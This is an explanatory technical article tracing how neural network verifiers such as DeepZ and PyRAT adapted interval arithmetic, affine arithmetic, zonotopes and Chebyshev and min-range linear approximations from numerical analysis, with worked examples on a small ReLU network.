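# Affine arithmetic and centered forms in neural network verification: what zonotope and linear-bound methods took from numerical analysis

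## What a network verifier has to bound, and why plain intervals are too wide

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given region. The strongest current verifiers do this by computing guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the network's outputs. Since the late 1950s, numerical analysts have worked on the closely related problem of bounding the value of a formula whose inputs may lie anywhere within certain ranges. They found early on that the simplest method, interval arithmetic, gives bounds that are correct but often far too wide. The remedies they developed include affine arithmetic, which records how quantities depend on common sources of uncertainty, and centered forms, which bound how far a function can move from its value at one point. Many of the methods verifiers now use resemble or descend from these remedies.

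The demand for such proofs comes from settings where even a rare failure is serious. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) calls formal guarantees essential for certification in areas such as robotics and autonomous systems. Testing alone cannot supply them. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a standard 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. If each pixel can take just two values, there are 2^784 images to check.

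### Networks, input boxes and sound bounds

Each layer of a feed-forward network first applies an affine function, z = Wx + b, where x is the layer's input, W contains fixed weights and b contains constants. It then applies an activation function to each entry of z, very commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, z). Without activation functions, the layers would combine into a single affine function, whose exact range over a box is easy to compute. Verification is difficult because the two kinds of step alternate.

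In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) writes the property to be proved as a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. One example, from Katz et al. (2017), is a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders by choosing the manoeuvre with the lowest score. The precondition is that the intruder is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while the aircraft is fast, and the postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. The simplest and most common precondition is a box, which gives each input an interval of allowed values. For an image classifier, the box might contain every image whose pixels each differ by at most 0.1 from those of a given photograph.

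A bound on an output is sound if no input in the box can violate it. If the postcondition requires an output to stay below 5, a sound upper bound of 4 proves the property for the whole box. For a classifier, the verifier computes a lower bound on the correct class's score minus each rival's score, and the proof succeeds if every lower bound is positive.

The reverse inference does not hold. If the sound upper bound is 6, the network may violate the property, or the bound may be loose. Rump (2005), in *Computer-assisted Proofs and Self-validating Methods*, describes the same asymmetry for self-validating methods, which are numerical methods designed to return guaranteed results. They may end in "don't know", but they never give a false answer. Loose bounds therefore leave true properties unproved but do not threaten correctness. The competition's scoring reflects how seriously the field takes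 wrong answers, since a tool earns 10 points for a correct result, nothing for an unknown one, and loses 150 for an incorrect one.

Computing exact output ranges would remove the ambiguity, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Verifiers therefore compute outer bounds and, where these are too loose, often split the problem into smaller pieces. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with this kind of splitting. Tighter bounds on each piece reduce the number of pieces needed.

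### Interval arithmetic and the dependency problem

Interval arithmetic replaces every number in a computation with an interval that contains it. The sum of two intervals runs from the sum of their lower endpoints to the sum of their upper endpoints. For subtraction, the smallest possible difference is the first interval's lower endpoint minus the second's upper endpoint, and the largest is the first's upper endpoint minus the second's lower endpoint. For a product, one multiplies each endpoint of the first interval by each endpoint of the second and keeps the smallest and largest of the four results. For example, the intervals [1, 2] and [−3, 5] have the sum [−2, 7], the difference [−4, 5] and the product [−6, 10].

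An increasing function such as ReLU maps [a, b] to [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]. For an affine function, one multiplies each input interval by its weight, swaps the endpoints where the weight is negative, and adds the results. Applying these rules layer by layer carries the input box through the whole network. This procedure is known in machine learning as interval bound propagation. It takes little compute, needing little more than two matrix operations for each one in an ordinary evaluation. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) ranks it as the fastest and loosest of the main bound-propagation methods.

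Each rule is sound because it returns an interval that contains every possible result of its operation, so a chain of rules is sound too. As Rump notes, the rules are also as tight as possible, because moving either endpoint inward would exclude a possible result. Excess width therefore arises only when operations are combined, specifically when the same quantity enters a computation more than once.

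*An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic* (Stolfi and de Figueiredo, 2003) gives the example of computing x − x for x in [2, 5]. The answer is always 0, but interval subtraction gives [2 − 5, 5 − 2] = [−3, 3], because the rule must also cover two unrelated quantities with the same range, one of which could be 2 while the other is 5. The dependency problem is the widening that occurs when interval arithmetic treats two occurrences of one quantity as unrelated. It also arises in neural networks. Albarghouthi gives a tiny network that adds x to −x. For inputs in [0, 1], the interval bound on its output is [−1, 1], although the output is always 0.

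Narrowing the input range does not make the overestimate smaller relative to the true range, as a second example from Stolfi and de Figueiredo shows. For x in [3, 5], the function x(10 − x) takes values in [21, 25]. Interval arithmetic computes [5, 7] for 10 − x and multiplies it by [3, 5] to get [15, 35], which is 5 times too wide. For x in [3.9, 4.1], the true range is [23.79, 24.19] and the interval result is [23.01, 25.01], which is again 5 times too wide.

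For an input interval [4 − r, 4 + r] with 0 < r ≤ 1, the interval result has width (4 + r)(6 + r) − (4 − r)(6 − r) = 20r. The true range has width 4r, so the interval result is five times as wide for every such r. Near x = 4, an increase in the first factor raises the product at a rate of 6, and the matching decrease in the second factor lowers it at a rate of 4, for a net rate of 2. Interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent, so it adds the rates and gets 10.

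Interval bounds are worse where the two effects cancel completely. Comba and Stolfi (1993), in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics*, evaluate the same function on [4, 6], where it has its maximum, and obtain [16, 36], which is 20 times as wide as the true range of [24, 25]. On [4.9, 5.1] the factor rises to 200, because the true width shrinks with the square of the input width while the interval width shrinks only in proportion to it. Cutting the input range into pieces narrows the bound only slowly. They estimate that a result 1,000 times too wide will probably need about 1,000 pieces.

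### A running example

The same effects appear in a network small enough to work through by hand:

o = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 both in [−1, 1].

This neuron comes from the network Singh and colleagues use to introduce their verifier, DeepPoly. The true range of its output o is [0, 2]. When x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both positive, o is their sum, 2·x1, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, o equals that one, which is also at most 2. When neither is positive, o is 0.

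Interval arithmetic gives the exact range [−2, 2] for both first-layer sums, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, because each input appears only once in each sum. The ReLU output ranges, [0, 2] each, are also exact. The final addition gives [0, 4], which is too wide because reaching 4 would require x2 = 1 in the first term and x2 = −1 in the second.

Both ReLU units in this example are unstable neurons, meaning their inputs can be negative or positive over the box. An unstable neuron is not linear there, so the example combines two difficulties, the bend in the ReLU and the dependency between the two terms. A second box, with x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1], isolates the dependency. Both sums now lie in [1, 4], so both units pass their inputs on unchanged and o equals 2·x1 throughout the box. The true range is [4, 6], but the interval bound is [2, 8].

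| Quantity | True range, x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] | Interval bound | True range, x1 in [2, 3], x2 in [−1, 1] | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [1, 4] | [1, 4] |
| x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [1, 4] | [1, 4] |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [1, 4] | [1, 4] |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [1, 4] | [1, 4] |
| o | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [4, 6] | [2, 8] |

The bound is twice as wide as the true range on the first box and three times as wide on the shifted one. The network is linear on the shifted box, so dependency causes all of the excess there. Shrinking that box around its centre leaves the factor at 3, just as narrowing the input left the factor at 5 for x(10 − x).

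The rest of the network in Singh and colleagues shows how this can make a proof fail. The goal is to prove that the first output always exceeds the second for inputs in [−1, 1]². The first output is h1 + h2 + 1 and the second is h2, where h1 and h2 are ReLU outputs from the previous layer. Their difference is h1 + 1, which is at least 1, so the property holds. Interval arithmetic bounds the first output by [1, 7] and the second by [0, 2], and subtracting these intervals gives a lower bound of −1, which is too low to prove the property. Subtracting the two formulas before evaluating them would avoid this problem, and later verifiers extend that idea from the last layer to the whole network.

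### How the excess grows with depth

In a chain of computations, the overestimation factors of the individual steps tend to multiply. The two sums of the running example map (x1, x2) to (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). Applying this map twice, with no ReLU in between, gives (2·x1, 2·x2), so inputs in [−1, 1] give outputs in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic doubles the width at each application and returns [−4, 4]. Each further pair of layers doubles the overestimation factor, so after 20 layers the bounds are 1,024 times too wide.

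This map only rotates, reflects and rescales the plane. But interval arithmetic wraps the turned square in a new upright box at every layer, and the corners of that box contain points that no input can reach. Hansen (2001) writes in *Publications Related to Early Interval Work of R. E. Moore* that Ramon Moore recognised this phenomenon and named it the wrapping effect. For neural networks, *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that layer-by-layer interval bounds can grow exponentially with the number of layers even when the true bound does not grow at all.

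Experiments suggest that this is more than a worst case. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports that, for a convolutional image classifier before training, the tightness of interval bounds fell polynomially with layer width and exponentially with the number of layers. This held for both ReLU and purely linear networks. Developers can train a network to have tight interval bounds, but without such training, plain intervals often become too wide to prove anything after a modest number of layers.

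### The classical remedies

Moore conceived of interval analysis in 1958 and published the first systematic book on it in 1966. In the obituary *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016), Eldon Hansen and Bill Walster recall that he readily admitted that interval methods gave surprisingly wide bounds for systems of linear equations. Centered forms date from the same early period. In *A generalized interval arithmetic*, Hansen (1975) reduced the loss of sharpness to a second-order effect, but warned that the method may not help when second-order quantities are not negligible. Comba and Stolfi introduced affine arithmetic in 1993. By Albarghouthi's account, intervals were first used in network verification in 2018. Analysts had designed the remedies largely for smooth formulas, but a ReLU has a corner at zero. The following sections test each remedy on networks, using the two boxes above, to see how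 much of its advantage remains at that corner.

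## Writing every neuron as an affine form with shared noise symbols

Interval arithmetic overestimates ranges because it keeps only two endpoints for each quantity and discards the formula that produced them. Affine arithmetic keeps part of that formula by writing every quantity as a linear expression in a common set of unknowns, so two effects of the same input can still cancel several steps later.

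### Affine forms and noise symbols

An affine form represents a quantity q as a central value plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

q = c + a1·ε1 + a2·ε2 + … + an·εn

The central value c and the coefficients a1, …, an are known numbers. Each noise symbol εi is an unknown between −1 and 1 that stands for one source of uncertainty, such as the value of one input. The same symbol can appear in the affine forms of many quantities.

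Each term ai·εi ranges from −|ai| to |ai|, because εi lies between −1 and 1. The symbols vary independently, so the terms can all reach their maximum, or all reach their minimum, at once. The range of the form is therefore [c − r, c + r], where r = |a1| + … + |an|.

An interval becomes an affine form with its midpoint as the central value and half its width as the coefficient of a new symbol. For example, [2, 5] becomes 3.5 + 1.5·ε1. Subtracting this form from itself gives exactly 0. A second, unrelated quantity with the same range gets its own symbol, 3.5 + 1.5·ε2, and the difference between the two is 1.5·ε1 − 1.5·ε2, which has the correct range [−3, 3]. Interval subtraction gives [−3, 3] in both cases because it uses only the endpoints.

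The method relies on a property that Stolfi and de Figueiredo call the fundamental invariant. At every point in a computation, a single assignment of values to the noise symbols makes every affine form equal to the true value of its quantity. In a network, each input from the box determines such an assignment, which makes every neuron's form equal to that neuron's value on that input. This is a stronger guarantee than a list of intervals provides, because the intervals contain each neuron's value but do not show which values occur together.

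### Why the joint range is a zonotope

Stolfi and de Figueiredo illustrate the difference with two forms that share the symbols ε1 and ε4:

x = 20 − 4·ε1 + 2·ε3 + 3·ε4

y = 10 − 2·ε1 + ε2 − ε4

The absolute values of x's coefficients add up to 9, so x lies in [11, 29]. Those of y's add up to 4, so y lies in [6, 14]. Intervals alone would allow every point in the rectangle [11, 29] × [6, 14]. But x reaches 29 only when ε1 = −1, ε3 = 1 and ε4 = 1, which makes y equal to 11 + ε2, between 10 and 12. By symmetry, y lies between 8 and 10 when x is 11, so (x, y) cannot reach any corner of the rectangle.

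One can build the set of reachable points one symbol at a time, starting from the centre (20, 10). Varying ε3 moves the point along a horizontal segment from (18, 10) to (22, 10). Varying ε2 as well sweeps this segment up and down by 1, producing a rectangle. The symbol ε1 changes x and y together, so it sweeps the rectangle along a slanted segment, producing a hexagon. Sweeping the hexagon in another direction with ε4 produces an octagon. The octagon has area 100, while its bounding rectangle has area 144.

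The same construction works for any number of forms. The possible values of n noise symbols fill an n-dimensional cube, and the affine forms map this cube to the joint values of the quantities. The image of the cube is a convex polytope called a zonotope. It is symmetric about its centre because reversing the sign of every symbol reflects a point through the centre.

The shape matters when a property compares two quantities. To check whether x is always larger than y, we can subtract their forms. This gives x − y = 10 − 2·ε1 − ε2 + 2·ε3 + 4·ε4, which has range [1, 19], so x is always larger. Subtracting the intervals instead gives [−3, 23], which includes negative values and so doesn't settle the question. *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) proves that this method of combining forms gives the exact extent of a zonotope in every direction. For a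 general polytope, finding that extent requires solving a linear program.

Comparing a classifier's class scores is a question of this kind. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) gives an example in which the property is y0 ≤ y1 and the analysis has produced the forms y0 = −2 + 3·ε0 + 2·ε1 and y1 = ε0 + 2·ε1. The separate ranges, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], overlap, so they don't prove the property. The difference y0 − y1 is −2 + 2·ε0, which lies in [−4, 0], so the property holds. PyRAT, a current verifier, therefore appends a layer to the network that computes such differences before it reads off any range.

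### Why weight layers lose nothing

Suppose z = αx + βy + ζ, where α, β and ζ are known constants. Substituting the affine forms of x and y, with central values x₀ and y₀, and collecting terms gives an affine form for z. Its central value is αx₀ + βy₀ + ζ, and its coefficient for each εᵢ is α times the coefficient in x plus β times the coefficient in y. This form equals αx + βy + ζ for every assignment of the symbols, so it needs no error term and preserves the fundamental invariant. Apart from rounding errors, it keeps all the information that the forms of x and y give about z.

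A weight layer consists entirely of such operations. Let c be the vector of central values of the layer's inputs, and let G be the matrix of their coefficients, with one row per neuron and one column per noise symbol. The inputs are then c + Gε, and the layer z = Wx + b gives

z = (Wc + b) + (WG)ε.

The verifier multiplies the central values and the coefficient matrix by the network's weights. Convolutions and residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, are also affine. The coefficient matrix has a column for every noise symbol, so it takes a lot of memory and computation when there are many symbols.

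Shared noise symbols keep the bounds exact through all 20 layers of the rotating map from the previous section, where the interval bounds ended up 1,024 times too wide. With x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, the first layer gives ε1 + ε2 and ε1 − ε2, and the second gives 2·ε1 and 2·ε2.

In a plain feed-forward network, all the loss therefore occurs at the activation functions. When an activation is not affine over its input range, affine arithmetic replaces it with an affine function plus a term a·εk, where a bounds the approximation error and εk is a new noise symbol. The new form is sound but contains less information than the original function, because the error depends on the inputs, while later steps treat εk as independent of them.

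Later layers can still cancel part of this error. If one ReLU output feeds two neurons, both of their forms contain εk, and a later subtraction reduces or removes its effect. Hansen's generalized interval arithmetic of 1975 also used linear expressions in the inputs. According to Stolfi's UNICAMP project page, *Affine Arithmetic*, however, it merges approximation errors with the input uncertainties, so an error made at one step cannot cancel at a later one. de Figueiredo and Stolfi (2002), in *Affine Arithmetic*, add that even affine operations are not exact in Hansen's scheme, whose coefficients are intervals.

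### The shifted box, exactly

In the shifted box of the running example, x1 lies in [2, 3] and x2 in [−1, 1], so the inputs become x1 = 2.5 + 0.5·ε1 and x2 = ε2. The remaining affine forms follow by addition and subtraction.

| Quantity | Affine form | Range of the form | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 2.5 + 0.5·ε1 + ε2 | [1, 4] | [1, 4] |
| x1 − x2 | 2.5 + 0.5·ε1 − ε2 | [1, 4] | [1, 4] |
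| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 2.5 + 0.5·ε1 + ε2 | [1, 4] | [1, 4] |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2.5 + 0.5·ε1 − ε2 | [1, 4] | [1, 4] |
| o | 5 + ε1 | [4, 6] | [2, 8] |

Both ReLU units pass their inputs on unchanged here, so the verifier can copy the forms. In the last step, +ε2 and −ε2 cancel, leaving 5 + ε1, which is 2·x1 written as an affine form. Its range, [4, 6], is the true range.

The two methods give the same result in every row but the last. Affine arithmetic does better there only because it records that the two ReLU outputs depend on x2 in opposite ways.

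On the original box, the two sums are ε1 + ε2 and ε1 − ε2. Both units are unstable there, so the verifier cannot copy the forms and must choose an approximation.

### Multiplying two uncertain quantities

Classical users of affine arithmetic could rarely confine themselves to affine operations, because their formulas often multiplied one uncertain quantity by another, as in x(10 − x) or the polynomial equation of a curved surface. The product of two affine forms contains a constant, terms with one noise symbol, and terms with two. The constant and the one-symbol terms already make up an affine form. The simplest way to handle the two-symbol terms is to replace them with a new noise symbol whose coefficient is the product of the two factors' total deviations.

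Stolfi and de Figueiredo work through the product of x = 30 − 4·ε1 + 2·ε2 and y = 20 + 3·ε1 + ε3. The affine part is 600 + 10·ε1 + 40·ε2 + 30·ε3. The remainder is (−4·ε1 + 2·ε2)(3·ε1 + ε3), whose factors lie in [−6, 6] and [−4, 4], so it lies in [−24, 24]. The resulting form is

xy = 600 + 10·ε1 + 40·ε2 + 30·ε3 + 24·ε4,

with range [496, 704]. Interval arithmetic multiplies [24, 36] by [16, 24] and gets [384, 864].

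They report that the affine result is 1.42 times as wide as the exact range, which they give as [528, 675], and that the interval result is 3.26 times as wide. The lower bound of that range is wrong, because setting all three symbols to −1 gives 32 · 16 = 512. The true range is [512, 675], and the correct factors are about 1.28 and 2.94, which still clearly favour affine arithmetic. Most of the gain comes from ε1, which lowers x while it raises y. Its two contributions to the product, −80·ε1 and +90·ε1, nearly cancel in the affine form, whereas interval arithmetic adds their sizes.

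The remainder can be bounded more tightly because the square of a noise symbol lies in [0, 1]. *Static Analysis of Numerical Algorithms* (Goubault and Putot, 2006) uses this fact in its multiplication rule. In the example, the remainder consists of −12·ε1², which lies in [−12, 0], and three mixed terms whose sum lies in [−12, 12]. The remainder therefore lies in [−24, 12] and the product in [496, 692], which reduces the overestimation factor to 1.20.

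Even with the simple rule, the ratio of the computed width to the true width approaches 1 as the input range shrinks. For x(10 − x) with x in [4 − r, 4 + r], the factors are 4 + r·ε1 and 6 − r·ε1. Their product is 24 + 2r·ε1 + r²·ε2, which has width 4r + 2r². The true width is 4r for r up to 1, so the overestimation factor is 1 + r/2, which is 1.5 for r = 1 and 1.05 for r = 0.1. With interval arithmetic, the factor stays at 5.

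Plain feed-forward networks avoid this step because every multiplication in a weight layer has a known constant as one of its factors. Attention layers, which are central to transformer models, need it because they compute scores by multiplying two sets of numbers that both depend on the input, then use the normalised scores to weight a third set that also depends on it. A zonotope analysis of such a layer therefore needs a product rule as well as a rule for activations. Lemesle and colleagues classify multiplication and division between layers as non-linear, along with activation functions.

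### From computer graphics to program analysis

Comba and Stolfi developed affine arithmetic for two tasks in computer graphics. One was ray tracing, which requires finding where a line of sight meets a curved surface. The x, y and z coordinates along a ray all depend on a single parameter, the distance travelled. Interval arithmetic doesn't track this dependence, so it effectively tests the whole box around the ray.

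The other task was locating a surface by repeatedly dividing space into cells and discarding every cell in which the function defining the surface cannot equal zero. In a two-dimensional test, Comba and Stolfi looked for a curve that passes through 66 of the smallest cells. With interval arithmetic, the program made 847 evaluations and kept 180 empty cells. With affine arithmetic, it made 451 evaluations and kept 4 empty cells, though each evaluation took more computation.

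The idea reached neural networks through research on verifying ordinary software. That research used abstract interpretation, a theory for reasoning about all possible runs of a program at once. An abstract domain is the family of simple descriptions, such as boxes or zonotopes, that an analysis may use for sets of values. An abstract transformer is a rule for one operation in the program. It takes a description of the possible values before the operation and returns one that covers every possible value afterwards. The interval rules for addition and multiplication are abstract transformers for boxes. Multiplying c and G by a weight matrix is an exact abstract transformer for zonotopes.

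In a 2006 paper, Goubault and Putot brought affine forms into this framework to analyse programs that compute with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. They cited Stolfi and de Figueiredo's introduction as their source for affine arithmetic. The analysis keeps the ideal real-valued result separate from the accumulated rounding errors. Unlike a formula in computer graphics, a program can reach the same line through either branch of an if-statement, so Goubault and Putot defined a join, an operation that merges two affine forms into one that covers both.

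Their analyser, Fluctuat, produced useful bounds where intervals gave none. One test program computes 1/A by Newton's method for A between 20 and 30. With intervals, the analysis ran for over 12,000 seconds and returned an unbounded range. With affine forms, it took 228 seconds, bounded the result by [0.0333, 0.05], and proved that the loop always stops after 5 to 9 iterations. Goubault and Putot used the domain on programs with about a thousand variables. They report that general polyhedra, which can express any set of linear constraints, become hard to use beyond about a hundred.

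A 2009 framework paper showed that a smaller zonotope is not always better. In its example, a function returns x + 1 when x is at least 0 and x − 1 otherwise. The program calls it with x in [−1, 1] and then subtracts x from the result, so the answer is always 1 or −1. If the input is ε1, the affine form ε1 + η1, with η1 a new symbol, covers both branches. Subtracting ε1 leaves η1, which gives the bound [−1, 1]. Another zonotope fits the function's graph more closely, but it uses only new symbols and so loses the link to ε1. The same subtraction then gives only [−3, 3]. The same situation arises in networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A verifier that replaces old symbols to get a tighter shape may lose more precision at the next addition than it gained.

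In *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*, Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2009) implemented this work in APRON, a library that offers several abstract domains through one interface, which let them compare zonotopes directly with the other domains. One test ran five steps of an iterative square-root method on a number between 16 and 20, so the true root lies in [4, 4.47].

| Abstract domain | Bound on the square root | Time in seconds |
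|---|---|---|
| Boxes | [0.51, 8.44] | 0.0001 |
| Polyhedra | [2.22, 6.56] | 310 |
| Zonotopes (Taylor1+) | [3.97, 4.51] | 0.001 |

Polyhedra are more expressive than zonotopes, but they handle non-linear operations poorly, and this method consists largely of multiplications. Zonotopes did less well when the analysis had to cover an unlimited number of loop iterations. For an industrial signal filter with a true output range of [−0.20, 1.20], Taylor1+ returned [−3.81, 4.81], about six times as wide as the true range. But it took only half a second, while boxes gave no finite bound and the authors stopped the polyhedra run after 24 hours. A year later, *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (2010), by the same three authors, extended the domain to handle conditions tested inside a program.

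### From program analysis to neural networks

In 2018, Gehr and colleagues introduced abstract interpretation to neural networks with the verifier AI2. It treats the network as a program and passes a zonotope through it layer by layer. It combines the two cases of a ReLU with a join, an operation taken from abstract interpretation. The same year, Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. They kept the zonotope domain because affine arithmetic is fast and exact on weight layers, but replaced the join with a direct rule for ReLU and added rules for the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh. On a network with 88,500 hidden units that had been trained to be robust, DeepZ proved 97% of the tested properties, in an average of 133 seconds each. Each property allowed every pixel of an image to change by up to 0.1.

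Networks are in some ways easier to analyze than the programs for which Goubault and Putot designed the domain. A feed-forward network has no loops, so the weakness that Taylor1+ showed on the signal filter does not arise. Once DeepZ had removed the join, the analysis needed only an exact rule for weight layers and an approximate rule for each type of activation. The new difficulty was scale, since 88,500 units is almost a hundred times the number of variables in the largest programs that Goubault and Putot mention.

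The network papers mostly cite the program analysts rather than the inventors of affine arithmetic. AI2 cites the 2010 paper on zonotope intersection. The DeepZ paper cites Taylor1+ for the zonotope domain and uses the term "affine arithmetic", but it does not cite Comba and Stolfi's 1993 paper. The Taylor1+ paper does, along with earlier work on zonotopes by Kühn (1998) and Girard (2005).

PyRAT has a more direct connection to affine arithmetic. Lemesle and colleagues develop the tool at CEA, the French research organisation where Goubault and Putot did their work on zonotopes, and they cite affine arithmetic itself, which Comba and Stolfi used to draw curves in 1993. Tristan Le Gall, one of PyRAT's three authors, also wrote *An Accurate Join for Zonotopes, Preserving Affine Input/Output Relations* (2012) with Goubault and Putot. PyRAT came second in the 2024 verification competition.

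## Choosing the straight line that replaces an activation function

Both ReLU units of the running example are unstable on the original box, so the verifier has to replace each with a straight line and a new noise symbol for the error. The choice of line is open, and numerical analysts had worked out two standard choices by 1997. DeepZ uses one for ReLU and the other for sigmoid and tanh.

### A line with an error band

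Suppose a neuron's input x has an affine form with range [l, u], and f is the activation function. The verifier picks a slope α, an offset β and an error δ such that

|f(x) − (αx + β)| ≤ δ for every x in [l, u].

The method then multiplies the affine form of x by α, adds β, and adds δ·εnew, where εnew is a noise symbol that appears in no other form. The result is sound because, for every x in the range, some value of εnew between −1 and 1 makes the new form equal to f(x).

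On a graph of f, the line and its error band cover a parallelogram with vertical sides of length 2δ at l and u, and two sloping edges parallel to the line. Any such parallelogram that contains the graph gives a sound result, but some are much larger than others. Stolfi and de Figueiredo illustrate this with the square root of x = 1 + 0.75·ε1, where x ranges over [0.25, 1.75]. The line 0.5x + 0.4 is sound with an error of 0.15, but the line 0.549x + 0.409 is sound with an error of only about 0.047.

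Keeping the error small matters because δ·εnew can later cancel only against quantities computed from this same neuron, while αx can cancel against any neuron that depends on the same inputs.

### Smallest error or exact range

The Chebyshev approximation is the line that minimises the largest error over the interval. For a curve that bends in only one direction, it lies halfway between the chord joining the curve's endpoints and the tangent parallel to that chord. Its largest error is half the vertical distance between the chord and the tangent. This construction gives the second line for the square root.

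The drawback of the Chebyshev form is that it can take values that the function cannot. The square root of a number in [0.25, 1.75] is at most 1.323, but the Chebyshev form reaches 1.416. The min-range approximation avoids this by using the line and error band with the smallest error among those whose output range equals the function's true range. De Figueiredo and Stolfi describe it in their 1997 monograph, *Self-Validated Numerical Methods and Applications*.

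For an increasing function, an exact output range forces the lower edge of the band to start at the point (l, f(l)) and the upper edge to end at (u, f(u)). A steeper slope brings these two edges closer together and so reduces the error. But if the slope exceeds the derivative of f at l, the curve drops below the lower edge just after l. If it exceeds the derivative at u, the curve rises above the upper edge just before u. When the derivative is smallest at one of the endpoints, the best slope is therefore that smallest derivative. Rump and Kashiwagi, in *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic*, give the resulting formulas:

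α = the smallest value of f′ on [l, u]

β = (f(l) + f(u) − α(l + u)) / 2

δ = (f(u) − f(l) − α(u − l)) / 2

For the square root on [0.25, 1.75], the two choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Line | Error | Range of the form | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 0.549x + 0.409 | 0.046 | [0.500, 1.416] | [0.500, 1.323] |
| Min-range | 0.378x + 0.533 | 0.128 | [0.500, 1.323] | [0.500, 1.323] |

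The min-range band gives the exact range but has almost three times the error. The exact range is useful if the computation stops here or if the next operation is undefined for some values, but the smaller error usually helps more if later steps subtract related quantities. Rump's Matlab toolbox INTLAB, which Rump and Kashiwagi's paper documents, lets the user switch between the two modes. INTLAB's *DEMOAFFARI A demonstration of the affine arithmetic package* applies the min-range mode to the arctangent on [2, 4] and prints [1.1071, 1.3259], the true range rounded outward.

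### The Chebyshev line for a ReLU

Now let f be a ReLU with l < 0 < u. For a slope λ between 0 and 1, the difference ReLU(x) − λx equals −λl at the left end. It falls to 0 at x = 0 and rises to (1 − λ)u at the right end. The band has to cover this whole spread, so the error is half the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. The first quantity grows with λ and the second shrinks, so the error is smallest where they are equal, at λ = u/(u − l). Slopes below 0 or above 1 only increase the spread. This gives

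λ = u/(u − l), β = δ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The offset and the error are equal because the lower edge of the band passes through the origin. The upper edge is the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). The construction is the same as for the square root, except that the corner at zero replaces the tangent point.

Singh and colleagues arrived at the same line for DeepZ by minimising the area over all sound parallelograms with vertical sides. For slopes λ up to u/(u − l), the area is (1 − λ)·u·(u − l), which decreases as λ grows. Beyond that point it is −λl·(u − l), which increases. The minimum is therefore at λ = u/(u − l), and the offset and error follow as above.

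The two derivations must agree. A parallelogram with vertical sides of length 2δ and width u − l has area 2δ(u − l), and the input range fixes the width, so the line that minimizes the area also minimizes the error δ. Stolfi and de Figueiredo stated in 2003 that, for any function of one variable, the Chebyshev criterion yields the minimum-area parallelogram with vertical sides that encloses the graph. DeepZ's rule is thus the Chebyshev approximation applied to ReLU.

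Singh and colleagues present their activation rules as the paper's new contribution. They do not use the terms "Chebyshev" or "min-range", and they cite neither the 2003 paper nor the 1997 monograph. They appear to have derived the rule independently. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023), Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri later described the same ReLU line as the one that minimises the new error term, and noted that this is equivalent to minimising the area.

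DeepZ, the method of Singh and colleagues, encloses a ReLU's graph in a parallelogram of area −ul. The smallest convex region around the graph is a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which has half that area. But a zonotope is symmetric about its centre and a triangle is not, so no set of affine forms can represent the triangle. A verifier that uses the triangle cannot rely on the simple sums of absolute values that make zonotopes fast, and typically solves linear programs instead.

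### Min-range for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh

Applied to an unstable ReLU, the min-range approximation loses all correlation. The true output range is [0, u], so the band may not go below 0 anywhere. But its lower edge must be at or below 0 at x = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0. If the edge sloped upward, it would be negative at l. A downward slope fails at the other edge, which must be at least u at the right end and would then exceed u at the left end. Only slope 0 remains, and the form is

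ReLU(x) = u/2 + (u/2)·εnew.

This is the interval [0, u] written as an affine form. It contains none of the symbols of x, so nothing computed from it can cancel against other neurons. Rump and Kashiwagi describe the same outcome for smooth functions with a maximum or minimum inside the interval, where the plain interval is the only min-range choice.

Sigmoid and tanh are more favourable because they keep rising everywhere. For these functions, DeepZ uses the slope

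λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)).

Singh and colleagues derive their approximation in two steps. They require the output range to be exactly [f(l), f(u)], then minimise the area among the parallelograms that satisfy this requirement. The smallest area gives the smallest error, so the result is by definition the min-range approximation. The formulas also match. An S-shaped function is steepest in the middle, so its derivative over any interval is smallest at one of the endpoints, and Rump and Kashiwagi's formula uses this smallest derivative as the slope. Rump and Kashiwagi apply their formula to tanh and call the result optimal.

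DeepZ therefore minimizes the error for ReLU, at the expense of an output range that is too wide, but keeps the range exact for sigmoid and tanh, which makes the error larger. Singh and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the derivation above suggests a reason for the ReLU case, since requiring an exact range would have reduced every unstable ReLU to an interval.

DeepZ's rule can add considerable error for tanh. On [−1, 1], it gives 0.420x with an error of 0.342. Rump and Kashiwagi also give a line that uses the slope of the chord, 0.762x, with an error of only 0.082. They note that this is still not the best line for an S-shaped function, and that finding the best one takes considerable effort. The chord line has a wider output range, ±0.843 instead of ±0.762. But if the next layer computes x − tanh(x), whose true range is about ±0.238, the chord line gives ±0.320 and DeepZ's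 rule gives ±0.922.

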